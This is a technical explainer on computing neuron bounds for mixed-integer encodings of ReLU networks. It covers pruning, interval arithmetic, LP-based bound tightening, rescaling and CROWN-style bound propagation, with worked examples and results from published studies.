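Tsay counts unstable neurons with interval bounds, so a lower count may mean that fewer neurons switch, or only that interval arithmetic can now prove stability for neurons that never switched. Each neuron proved stable saves the solver one binary variable in either case, but someone who already computes exact bounds would gain only if fewer neurons switch.

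### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons from a trained network, usually the smallest ones, and is often followed by retraining. Unlike eliminating stable neurons, pruning changes the function the network computes.

Lastrucci and colleagues tested more than 1,000 networks and found that pruning made optimization 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains for the most complex networks. Removing 60% of the neurons removed about 60% of the binary variables, but removing 80% of the individual weights removed only 13% to 32% of the binary variables, because a neuron keeps its variable as long as it has an incoming weight. Without incoming weights, a neuron's output is the constant max(0, b), where b is its bias. We can multiply that constant by the outgoing weights, add the results to the next layer's biases and delete the neuron without further changing the network's output.

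Pruning helped both by removing binary variables and by tightening the relaxations of the remaining neurons, since setting a weight to zero can never widen the interval bounds. The loss of accuracy was small for the largest networks, but for a small, deep and narrow network the average percentage error rose by up to 70 points when 99% of the weights were removed.

Pruning can also increase solve time. Plate and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons from their L1-trained peaks networks and retrained them briefly. With bounds from linear programs, the integer programs for the pruned networks took 8.2 seconds to solve, compared with 3.3 seconds for the originals. The pruned networks were also much less accurate.

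One method alters neurons that are almost stable, meaning that they are in the same state for at least 90% of sample inputs. It shifts their biases until they stay in that state for every sample, then corrects the next layer's biases for the average error and merges neurons that behave alike. For surrogates of a biomass gasifier with eight hidden layers of 30 neurons, the solver did not finish on any of the five original networks within two hours, even with bounds from linear programs. It finished on all five altered networks in an average of 53 seconds, including the time to alter them. The mean absolute error on test data doubled from 0.0011 to 0.0022.

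The samples do not prove that an altered neuron is stable. Fixing its binary variable at 1 forces a ≥ 0, which silently excludes any input that would turn the neuron off. A planner looking for a good operating point may accept this and check the result against the original model. This is not acceptable for verification, because an excluded input may be an adversarial example, and a proof about a pruned or altered network does not apply to the original.

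## How does interval arithmetic compute bounds, and why do they widen with depth?

Interval arithmetic produced the bounds −3.5 and 0.5 that made p look unstable in the example network. The method needs no solver and takes almost no time, so most people who encode a network start with it. Machine-learning papers usually call it interval bound propagation (IBP). *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) traces it to work by Sunaga in 1958.

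### Two forms of the rule

Suppose a neuron has pre-activation a = w1·h1 + … + wn·hn + b, and each hj lies between Lj and Uj. The largest possible value of wj·hj is wj·Uj if the weight is positive and wj·Lj if it is negative. Adding these up gives the upper bound, and swapping L and U gives the lower one:

- u = b + (sum of wj·Uj over positive weights) + (sum of wj·Lj over negative weights)
- l = b + (sum of wj·Lj over positive weights) + (sum of wj·Uj over negative weights)

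The neuron's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the next layer uses these two numbers as its L and U. Plate and colleagues leave this clipping implicit in their rule, but code has to include it. If l = −3 and u = −1, the neuron always outputs 0, which is outside [−3, −1], so passing on the unclipped interval could make later bounds invalid.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use midpoints and radii instead. Let m hold the midpoints (L + U)/2 of a layer's inputs and ρ their radii (U − L)/2. If W is the weight matrix and |W| contains the absolute values of its entries, then:

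- the midpoints of the pre-activations are W·m + b
- their radii are |W|·ρ

Subtracting and adding the radius gives the same l and u as before. This form takes two matrix-vector products per layer, while the form with positive and negative weights takes four. For a whole network, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) puts the computation at roughly two and four ordinary evaluations of the network, respectively.

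In the example network, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1. All first-layer weights are 1 or −1, so a1 and a2 have radius 2. After clipping, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], which has midpoint 1 and radius 1. The same steps give the second layer's bounds.

| Pre-activation | Midpoint | Radius | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| a2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
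| p | −1.5 | 2 | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−3.5, −1.5] |
| q | −0.5 | 2 | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, −0.5] |
| r | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

One more step bounds the output: y is at most 0.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 4, twice its true maximum. (There are cruder rules. One that Badilla and colleagues tested gives all neurons in a layer the same bound, which here would be ±7.5 for p, q and r.)

### Why the first layer is exact

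The table shows no error for a1 and a2, and this holds for the first layer of any network whose input domain is a box. The bound u is the sum of the largest value of each term, so a cannot exceed it. The pre-activation a reaches u when each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. This point is a corner of the box, so it is an allowed input, and u is the true maximum. The opposite corner gives l. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use only interval arithmetic for the first layer, even when they have slower methods available.

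The argument holds only if each input can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Suppose the inputs of the example network must also satisfy |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1. Each input still ranges over [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic still gives a1 ≤ 2. But the constraint excludes the corner (1, 1), and the true maximum of a1 is 1.

Surrogate models often have such constraints. For example, if x1 and x2 are the shares of two ingredients in a mixture, each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the sum.

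For some of these domains, the first-layer bounds have exact formulas. When the absolute values of the inputs add up to at most 1, the maximum pre-activation is the bias plus the largest absolute weight. When the inputs lie in a ball of radius ε around a point, the maximum is the pre-activation at that point plus ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. For other domains described by linear inequalities, solving one small linear program per bound gives the exact bound, since no ReLU comes before the first layer.

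### The lost dependency

The same difficulty arises at the second layer even when the input domain is a box, because the first layer's outputs do not fill a box. In the example network, h1 + h2 is at most 2, so the possible outputs (h1, h2) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

Interval arithmetic keeps only the separate ranges of h1 and h2, which replaces the triangle with the square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. At the corner (2, 2), h1 + h2 is 4. No input reaches that corner, because h1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and h2 = 2 requires (1, −1). The upper bounds on p and q are therefore both too high by 2.

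The bounds on r = h1 − h2 are exact because the triangle contains both (2, 0), where r is largest, and (0, 2), where r is smallest. Interval arithmetic gives a loose bound only when the corner it uses is unreachable.

The loss of dependency doesn't come from the ReLUs. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, make this clear by removing them. For two linear layers with weight matrices W1 and W2 and inputs that vary by ±ε, the radii are:

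- exact: |W2·W1|·ε
- by interval arithmetic: |W2|·|W1|·ε

The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. Adding the two first-layer pre-activations of the example network gives (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values before the x2 terms can cancel, so it gives an upper bound of 4.

Merging consecutive linear layers before bounding them can therefore tighten the bounds. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of a classifier, where the last layer computes one score per class and the verifier needs the difference between two scores. Suppose class A has the score h1 + h2 and class B has the score h1, where h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 2]. B's score minus A's is −h2, which is never positive, so B never scores higher than A. Bounding the scores separately gives [0, 4] for A and [0, 2] for B, which allows a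 difference of up to 2 and so doesn't rule out B scoring higher.

A ReLU between the layers prevents this merging unless the bounds show that the neuron is stable. Interval arithmetic also drops the connection between a neuron's input and its output. *IBP Regularization* describes it as a relaxation that replaces the graph of each ReLU with a rectangle, so an unstable neuron may output anything from 0 to u, whatever its pre-activation a is. The triangle in the LP relaxation lowers the maximum output when a is low.

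Interval bounds are exact at every depth in networks without negative weights. Raising any input to such a network can never lower a neuron's pre-activation, so all neurons reach their maximum at the same corner of the input box. But Mao and colleagues note that requiring non-negative weights makes networks much less expressive.

### Growth from one layer to the next

Stacking copies of the example network's first layer shows what happens in a deeper network. Each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs and applies a ReLU to both. The original inputs again range over [−1, 1].

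| Layer | Sum: true maximum | Sum: interval upper bound | Difference: true range | Difference: interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | [0, 2] | [−2, 4] |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | [0, 4] | [−4, 6] |

Some of the growth is real, since the true maximum of the sum doubles every two layers from the second layer on, because (s + d) + (s − d) = 2s. Interval bounds grow faster. The bound on the sum in one layer becomes the bound on the difference in the next, so each new bound on the sum is the total of the previous two, giving 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26 and so on. These are doubled Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.62 per layer, compared with 1.41 for the true maximum. By the twentieth layer, the interval bound is 21,892 and the true maximum is 1,024.

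Loose bounds add unnecessary binary variables to the integer program. From the third layer on, the difference neuron is never negative, since it subtracts max(0, d) from a sum that is at least as large, but its interval bounds include negative values in every layer. In a stack of 20 layers, only three neurons actually switch, two in the first layer and one in the second. Interval bounds would add 18 binary variables to the three the program needs.

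### Growth in random and trained networks

Mao and colleagues measure looseness by dividing the exact width of the output range by the interval width, so a ratio of 1 means that interval arithmetic is exact. For two linear layers with random weights and n neurons between them, they derive a ratio of about √(π/(2n)), which is 0.056 for 500 neurons. The ratio shrinks as n grows because a sum of n terms with random signs typically grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n.

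The bounds become much looser with depth. With L layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. A six-layer network with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer would have a ratio below 0.0002. The proof covers linear networks, but Mao and colleagues observed the same exponential decline in untrained convolutional ReLU networks.

Training does not necessarily fix this. A four-layer image classifier that Mao and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, had a ratio of 0.001, so its interval bounds were about a thousand times as wide as the exact ones. They computed this figure for extremely small input boxes, on which no neuron switches on or off, so all of the looseness comes from lost cancellation between layers. On a small digit classifier, they checked such estimates against exact values from integer programs and found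 an average error of at most 0.5% for boxes up to the size used in training.

A network can be trained to have tight interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers on a loss computed from the interval bounds, gradually increasing the box size, and the resulting networks had useful bounds. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, this kind of training raised the ratio from 0.001 to 0.803 but lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 63.0%. That is a large loss of accuracy if the only purpose is to make an integer program easier to solve.

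Philip Sosnin and Calvin Tsay compared interval and exact bounds on small controllers in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. They trained 100 networks in each of two shapes, with 60 neurons per network.

| Shape | Interval width of output | Exact width | Ratio of interval to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 60 | 32.56 | 28.76 | 1.1 |
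| Six layers of 10 | 130.29 | 22.78 | 5.7 |

The comparison is imperfect because the input domain was not a box, so even the first layer's interval bounds could be loose. This affects both shapes, but the deep networks have by far the larger error. Computing the deep networks' interval bounds took 0.04 seconds on average.

The same study also applied the controllers repeatedly over several time steps, which amounts to stacking copies of a network. A good controller steers the system back to its target, so the true range of states should shrink at every step. The exact bounds did shrink, but the interval bounds grew exponentially. After four steps with the six-layer controllers, the average relaxation gap was over 2.2 million percent with interval bounds and 40% with exact ones.

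How fast the bounds grow also depends on the activation function and the training method. Plate and colleagues found that interval bounds stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in a ten-layer network whose neurons could output at most 5. The cap limits the next layer's inputs regardless of the earlier bounds. But each capped neuron needs a second binary variable, and the average solve time was only 3% shorter than with ordinary ReLUs. When training used dropout, which switches off random neurons, at a 10% rate, bounds were almost 13 times as wide on average as without it, and solving took nearly six times as long.

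### Rescaling a network without changing it

If large weights make the bounds grow, one might try to shrink a trained network's weights by rescaling its neurons. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by c. The network still computes the same function because max(0, c·a) = c·max(0, a).

Each hidden neuron i can have its own factor ci. The weight from neuron j to neuron i is then multiplied by ci/cj. Plate and colleagues choose the factors that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all weights and biases. The fractions make this problem non-convex, but writing each factor as the exponential of a new variable turns every term into an exponential of a linear expression. A sum of such terms is convex, so a solver can find the best factors reliably.

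In a network with ten hidden layers, this scaling reduced the hidden layers' big-M constants to about the size that linear programs give on the original network. The output bounds did not change, because the output neurons have no factor of their own and the factors of all earlier layers cancel.

The example network shows why the smaller constants are no tighter. With c = 1/2 for both first-layer neurons, their pre-activations range over [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2], and their interval bounds shrink to match. The weights into p double, so p = 2·h1 + 2·h2 − 3.5, with h1 and h2 between 0 and 1. The bounds on p are still −3.5 and 0.5.

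The big-M inequalities show why the LP relaxation stays as loose as before. Call the rescaled quantities a′ = c·a, h′ = c·h, l′ = c·l and u′ = c·u, and keep z as it is. For the rescaled neuron they are:

- c·h ≥ 0
- c·h ≥ c·a
- c·h ≤ c·a − c·l(1 − z)
- c·h ≤ c·u·z

Dividing each line by c gives back the original inequality, even when z is fractional. In the next layer, the weight w/c multiplies c·h, which still gives w·h. Every solution of the original relaxation therefore corresponds to one solution of the rescaled relaxation with the same input, binaries and output. The bounds are identical at the root and at any node where the solver has fixed the same binary variables. Since c is positive, l and u keep their signs, so no neuron becomes stable.

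If we divided all first-layer weights and biases by a million and multiplied the next layer's weights by a million, the first layer's constants would become tiny, but in exact arithmetic the program would be just as hard to solve.

Plate and colleagues tested rescaling only on the 360 networks in their study that had ordinary ReLUs, because the scaling rule fails for ReLUs with a fixed cap on their output. The table compares each variant with the original networks under interval bounds. The time ratios include only problems that the solver finished in both versions.

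| Variant | Bound width | Additional stable neurons | Solve time | Solved within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, interval bounds | 1 | – | 1 | 303 |
| Rescaled, interval bounds | 0.388 | none | 0.936 | 307 |
| Rescaled, then tightened with linear programs | 0.160 | 7.2 percentage points | 0.467 | 299 |

Rescaling alone gives a small gain even though the two programs are equivalent. Their solve times can differ because solvers round numbers, apply fixed tolerances and choose branching variables by rules that may depend on the size of the coefficients.

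The last row shows a larger reduction in solve time than tightening alone, which cut it to 0.57 times its former value, but the 0.57 is an average over all 1,080 networks, including the capped ones, whose bounds linear programs improve less. In exact arithmetic, rescaling a network only multiplies the linear programs' bounds by c, so the tightening probably accounts for nearly all of the speedup. Plate and colleagues add that a few networks with very large gains may dominate the average.

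The study appeared in *Optimization and Engineering* in 2026. In their later work on region-reduced networks, Plate and colleagues still list exact transformations that lower the big-M constants as useful. Their new experiments compare original, region-reduced, pruned and retrained smaller networks, but include no new run times for rescaling.

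## How does linear programming tighten the bounds layer by layer?

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on p and q because it treats h1 and h2 as unrelated, although both depend on the same two inputs. A linear program can account for this shared dependence. It contains the inputs, the equation for each pre-activation and the triangle relaxation of each earlier ReLU, and the solver finds the largest value of p consistent with all of them.

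Optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT) minimizes and maximizes each pre-activation subject to constraints that describe the network. LP-based OBBT lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, so each subproblem is a linear program.

### The algorithm

Grimstad and Andersson set out a general procedure that covers several kinds of bound tightening. With linear programs, it comes down to five steps:

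1. Compute interval bounds for every neuron.
2. Go to the next layer, starting with the first. Build a linear program from the input domain and the relaxed encodings of all neurons in earlier layers.
3. For each neuron in the layer, minimize and then maximize its pre-activation a over this program.
4. Store the two results as the neuron's new l and u. If l ≥ 0, replace its encoding with h = a, and if u ≤ 0, with h = 0.
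5. Return to step 2 until no layers remain.

The new bounds are valid because every real input, together with the values the network computes from it, satisfies the constraints of the linear program. The program's maximum is therefore at least as high as the true maximum.

The linear program for a neuron can leave out all later layers and the other neurons in its own layer. Whatever the earlier layers output, each of these neurons has some output that satisfies its own inequalities, so including them would not tighten the bounds unless the problem also limits the network's output. The program can also leave out the binary variables, because the three sides of each neuron's triangle describe the same relaxation without them.

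### The linear program for p and q

In the example network, interval arithmetic already gives the exact bounds −2 and 2 for a1 and a2. The upper edges of their triangles are therefore:

- h1 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2
- h2 ≤ (a2 + 2)/2

Since a1 + a2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, adding the two lines gives

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel here. Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation, which is why it gives 4. Subtracting the constants gives p ≤ −0.5 and q ≤ 0.5, so p is stably inactive and needs no binary variable, while q still looks unstable.

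The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, so the remaining error of 1 comes entirely from the triangles. The lower bounds on p and q and both bounds on r were already exact, so the linear programs do not change them.

### Why the layers come in order

The bounds of earlier neurons appear as coefficients in the linear program for a later one. If these bounds are loose, the triangles are large and the new bound is loose too. Tightening the layers in order from input to output ensures that every linear program uses the final bounds of all earlier layers.

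The stacked network from the last section, in which each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, shows the effect.

| Layer | Sum: true maximum | Linear programs | Intervals | Difference: true range | Linear programs | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] | [−2, 4] |
| 4 | 4 | 6.375 | 10 | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 4] | [−4, 6] |

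If we tighten layer 4 before layer 3, the linear programs for layer 4 contain the interval bounds −2 and 4 for the third difference neuron. The upper bound on the fourth sum is then 6.83 instead of 6.375, and the lower bound on the fourth difference is −1.33 instead of −0.75.

In the table, the difference neurons in layers 3 and 4 look unstable even with linear programs, although they are never negative, and the error in the bound on the sum still tends to grow with depth. Plate and colleagues saw similar growth in a trained network with ten hidden layers. Linear programs cut the last layer's big-M constants by roughly two orders of magnitude compared with interval arithmetic, but the constants still grew exponentially from layer to layer.

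The order in which neurons within a layer are tightened does not affect their bounds. Tightening one neuron changes only its own encoding, which does not appear in the linear programs for the other neurons in the layer. All the linear programs for a layer can therefore run in parallel, which Sosnin and Tsay mention as an advantage in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*.

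Even when each linear program includes the whole network, the order in which a layer's neurons are processed seems to matter little. Grimstad and Andersson expected this, since neurons in the same layer could then influence one another only through constraints on later layers. According to Plate and colleagues, Rössig and Petkovic (2021) compared several ways of ordering a layer's neurons and found no advantage over a simple fixed order.

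One pass through the network is normally enough, because a second would solve the same linear programs and return the same bounds. Grimstad and Andersson did get tighter bounds from repeated passes on ten randomly initialized networks with 50 hidden neurons each. The average distance between bounds fell from 3.66 with interval arithmetic to 2.25 after one pass and 1.94 after several, compared with 1.26 for the exact bounds. But these problems also required the output to lie between −1 and 1. The networks' actual outputs always met this condition, but the relaxation could violate it, so the condition added information that a network alone does not provide.

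### Solving fewer linear programs

The method solves two linear programs per neuron, which means ten for the example network and almost 215,000 for the residual network with 107,496 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues verified. The programs also get larger with depth, because each one contains all the layers before its neuron. Grimstad and Andersson ran tests on approximated quadratic functions, with two networks in each problem. Bounding took 0.024 seconds when the two networks had 30 hidden neurons in total and 3.17 seconds when they had 320, about 130 times as long for 11 times as many neurons.

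Many of these linear programs are unnecessary. Those for the first layer are the easiest to drop, because interval bounds there are already exact when the input domain is a box. Dropping them leaves six linear programs for the example network.

Witte, Lüthje and colleagues, in *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks*, observed the same pattern in networks with smooth activation functions. They used a method that needs less computation and derives bounds from the slopes of the relaxation. It made no difference in networks with one hidden layer but helped from the second layer on. For the deepest networks they tried, with six hidden layers, it reduced computing time by up to two orders of magnitude.

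Neurons that interval arithmetic has already proved stable need no linear programs either. Their encoding contains no big-M constants, and any bound from a linear program would follow from constraints already in the relaxation, so skipping the linear programs loses nothing. Rerunning interval arithmetic from the new bounds after each layer is therefore worthwhile, since it takes very little computation and may prove more neurons stable. In the stacked network, rerunning it after the linear programs for layer 3 lowers the interval bound on the fourth sum from 10 to 7.5.

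A neuron may also become stable after the first of its two optimizations. For p, the upper interval bound of 0.5 is closer to zero than the lower bound of −3.5, so it makes sense to maximize first. The maximum is −0.5, which proves that p is always off, so the minimization is unnecessary.

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) stops solving a subproblem once the bounds show that the neuron is stable. When maximizing the pre-activation, the solver holds an upper bound that falls as it works. Once this bound reaches zero, the neuron is stably inactive, so the solver can stop without finding the exact maximum. When minimizing, it can stop as soon as its lower bound exceeds zero, because the neuron is then stably active. The paper applies this rule to integer programs, but it also works for linear programs if the solver uses a method that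 produces these bounds as it runs, such as the dual simplex method.

Filtering removes linear programs that cannot improve a bound. If some point that satisfies all the constraints already attains the current bound, no linear program can tighten it. The open-source solver SCIP looks for such points in three places, as Weltge explains in *prop_obbt.h*:

- the solution of the last LP relaxation it solved
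- the solutions of the bounding problems it has solved so far
- the solutions of extra linear programs that push many variables toward their bounds at the same time

By default, SCIP uses existing solutions for filtering but doesn't solve the extra linear programs.

A neural network offers an even cheaper supply of points, because running it on any input in the domain produces one. In the example network:

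- (−1, 0) turns both first-layer neurons off, so p = −3.5 and q = −2.5, which are their lower interval bounds
- (1, 1) gives r = 2, its upper bound
- (1, −1) gives r = −2, its lower bound

These three evaluations make four of the six remaining linear programs unnecessary. The last two maximize p and q, which differ only by a constant, so a single linear program that maximizes h1 + h2 gives both maxima. This leaves one linear program to solve instead of the original ten.

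Such savings are not typical of deep networks. When a neuron's interval bounds are very loose, no feasible point comes near them, so filtering removes little. But a linear program is also most likely to help with these neurons.

The remaining linear programs for a layer have the same constraints and differ only in their objectives. The optimal solution of one is therefore a feasible starting point for the next, and the simplex method may need only a few steps from there. The order in which the neurons are processed can affect the speed but not the resulting bounds. SCIP chooses this order greedily by default, and Weltge and Mueller still list better warm starts among the planned improvements in *prop_obbt.c*.

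Solving a linear program also gives an inequality that can be reused. For p, the calculation above proved p ≤ x1 − 1.5 as well as p ≤ −0.5. For q, it proved q ≤ x1 − 0.5. If the main search later restricts x1 to at most 0.5, q is stably inactive in that branch, and the solver can establish this without another linear program. Weltge describes how SCIP builds such inequalities from the dual solutions of its bounding problems and can apply them during branch and bound.

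However, by default, SCIP runs OBBT only for non-binary variables that occur in nonlinear constraints. The big-M encoding is linear apart from its binary variables, so users cannot rely on SCIP to tighten the pre-activation bounds this way.

### Solving over a window of layers

The linear program for a neuron in layer 20 includes all 19 layers before it. Using a window means including only the last few of these layers and letting each output that enters the window vary independently within its known bounds. The resulting bounds remain valid because this only drops constraints. With a fixed window length and layers of equal width, the linear programs are all about the same size, so the total time grows in proportion to the depth.

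In networks with connections that skip layers, a neuron may depend directly on a layer outside the window. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* therefore uses a breadth-first search through the network's connections to find the layers that a subproblem has to include.

Sosnin and Tsay tested windows of a single layer on their six-layer controllers. The table shows the results over four control steps.

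| Bounding method | Bounding time (s) | Average relaxation gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 2,217,424 |
| One-layer windows | 1.65 | 66,960 |
| Linear programs over all earlier layers | 9.36 | 5,016 |

The windows took less than a fifth of the time that the full linear programs needed, but left a gap 13 times as large.

The comparison probably makes the windows' bounds look tighter than they would be with relaxed binary variables. On a single controller, the windows' average output width was 33.11, slightly narrower than the 33.37 from full linear programs. A linear program over part of a network cannot give tighter bounds than one over the whole network, so the windows very likely kept their binary variables.

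### What a stronger relaxation adds

The linear programs give tighter bounds if they use a stronger relaxation than the triangle. In the example network, the tightest relaxation of the first neuron in terms of x1 and x2 replaces the triangle's upper edge with two inequalities, h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2. For the second neuron they are h2 ≤ 1 + x1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, the true maximum, so the linear programs now prove that q is always off as well. However, this relaxation makes the linear programs larger. *Partition-based formulations* offers a compromise that divides the inputs into groups and needs bounds on each group's share of the weighted sum. These bounds can come from interval arithmetic or from two more linear programs per group.

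Sosnin and Tsay measured this trade-off on 100 of the six-layer controllers. With the ordinary triangle, the average output width was 33.37 and bounding took 0.67 seconds. Two groups per neuron reduced the width to 27.61 in 2.10 seconds, and four groups reduced it to 26.52 in 3.35 seconds, so most of the gain came from the first split. Integer programs found the exact width, 22.78, in 5.47 seconds, so on networks this small the strongest linear programs were not much faster than an exact computation.

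### The study of 1,080 networks

Plate and colleagues ran the largest test of LP-based OBBT on surrogate models. They trained networks to imitate three functions of two variables (peaks, Ackley and Himmelblau), varying four properties:

- between one and ten hidden layers
- 25 or 50 neurons per layer
- an ordinary ReLU, or one with its output capped at 2 or 5
- no L1 penalty during training, or one of five strengths

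This gave 1,080 networks. The Gurobi solver then minimized each network's output twice, once with interval bounds and once with bounds from linear programs.

The linear programs roughly halved the bound widths and cut the solve time by 43%, but barely changed the number of problems that Gurobi finished.

The networks with capped ReLUs probably lower these averages. In the one such network that Plate and colleagues plotted, linear programs noticeably tightened the bounds in only the first few layers.

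The figure of 0.57 most likely leaves out the time spent computing bounds. Plate and colleagues describe it as a ratio of computing times for the main problem, and they don't report how long the linear programs took or mention adding that time. The largest networks had 500 hidden neurons, so each needed up to 1,000 linear programs. When Gurobi solves the main problem in a fraction of a second, running these linear programs could easily take more time than it saves.

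Grimstad and Andersson reported solve times both with and without the time spent computing bounds. For functions of three variables, tightening the bounds with linear programs cut the average solve time from 0.42 to 0.27 seconds but raised the total, including bounding, from 0.48 to 0.51 seconds. For functions of four variables, the total fell from 3.58 to 1.73 seconds.

In Plate and colleagues' study, whether Gurobi solved a problem depended more on how the network was trained than on which bounds were used. Across both sets of bounds, Gurobi finished 151 of 360 runs on networks trained without an L1 penalty and 349 of 360 on those trained with the strongest one. Tightening the bounds with linear programs sped up problems that Gurobi could already solve, but it did little for the large networks trained without the penalty.

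On Sosnin and Tsay's four-step control problems with six-layer networks, Gurobi solved 86 of 100 within an hour each using bounds from linear programs, compared with 76 using interval bounds. On the problems that it solved with every bounding method in the study, the average solve time fell from 996 seconds with interval bounds to 423 seconds with bounds from linear programs, which took about nine seconds to compute.

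## Can bound propagation replace the linear programs?

The upper bounds on p and q in the example network did not require a linear programming solver. Adding the upper edges of two triangles gave h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, and the largest value of x1 + 2 on the input box is 3. Bound propagation does this kind of calculation for every neuron. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines, works back through the layers to the inputs, and computes the bound over the input box.

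The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

### CROWN step by step

Suppose we want an upper bound on a neuron's pre-activation a, and already have bounds l and u for every neuron in the earlier layers. CROWN takes five steps:

1. Write a as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias.
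2. Replace each output with a line in that neuron's own pre-activation. If the output's coefficient is positive, use a line that lies above the ReLU. If it is negative, use one that lies below.
3. Write those pre-activations as weighted sums of the outputs one layer further back, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Put each input with a positive coefficient at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient at its lower limit.

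For a lower bound on a, swap the lines in step 2 and the limits in step 5.

Stable neurons need no approximation, since h = a and h = 0 are already linear. For an unstable neuron, the upper bound is the upper edge of the triangle, h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). The lower bound is h ≥ αa, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid because αa is never greater than max(0, a).

Step 5 uses the same rule as interval arithmetic, which applies it at every layer. CROWN applies it only once, after terms of opposite sign have canceled in step 3. If the input domain is a ball instead of a box, step 5 has a similar closed formula.

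### Choosing the lower slope

In the example network, a1 and a2 both range from −2 to 2. To bound r = h1 − h2 from above, we need the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2:

r ≤ (a1 + 2)/2 − α·a2 = (1/2 − α)x1 + (1/2 + α)x2 + 1

With α = 0, the largest value on the box is 2, the true maximum of r. With α = 1, it is 3, which is worse than the interval bound of 2. The value 3 occurs at (−1, 1), where a2 = −2. The second neuron outputs 0 there, but the line h2 ≥ a2 allows an output of −2. Interval arithmetic avoids this error because it keeps h2 ≥ 0.

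CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is α·l²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)·u²/2 to the right. The total area is linear in α, so either α = 0 or α = 1 always minimizes it. For h2 the two bounds are equally far from zero, so every slope gives the same area, 2. The rule then sets α = 1, which is the worst possible choice for r. The values of l and u alone don't determine which slope is best for a particular neuron in a later layer.

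The table shows what CROWN's rule gives for the whole second layer.

| Pre-activation | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Better of the two | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−5.5, −0.5] | [−3.5, −0.5] | [−3.5, −0.5] |
| q | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−4.5, 0.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] |
| r | [−2, 2] | [−3, 3] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

CROWN tightens both upper bounds that interval arithmetic left too loose, but it loosens the other four bounds. When both methods give valid bounds, the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound are also valid. Combining the two methods in this way gives exactly the bounds from the linear programs here. In a deeper network the combination will usually be looser than the linear programs, but it is never looser than either method alone. Interval bounds take almost no time to compute, so there is no good reason to omit them. Running CROWN a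 second time with all lower slopes at 0 is another easy addition.

The area rule does work well on average. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. In the example this slope is 1/2, which yields r ≤ 2, a tighter bound than CROWN's. But on image classifiers with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified input changes 19% to 26% larger with CROWN's slopes than with Fast-Lin's.

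### Tuning the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as parameters to optimize. Its method, now called α-CROWN, computes a bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, then adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound. The calculation uses the same operations as a neural network, so standard training software can compute the gradients.

For r, the bound is 2α + 1 when α is above 1/2, and 2 when α is anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes three steps:

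| Step | Slope α | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 |

After that, the gradient is zero and the slope stops changing. If a step takes a slope outside 0 to 1, the method moves it back to the nearest endpoint. Every row of the table gives a valid bound, so we can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

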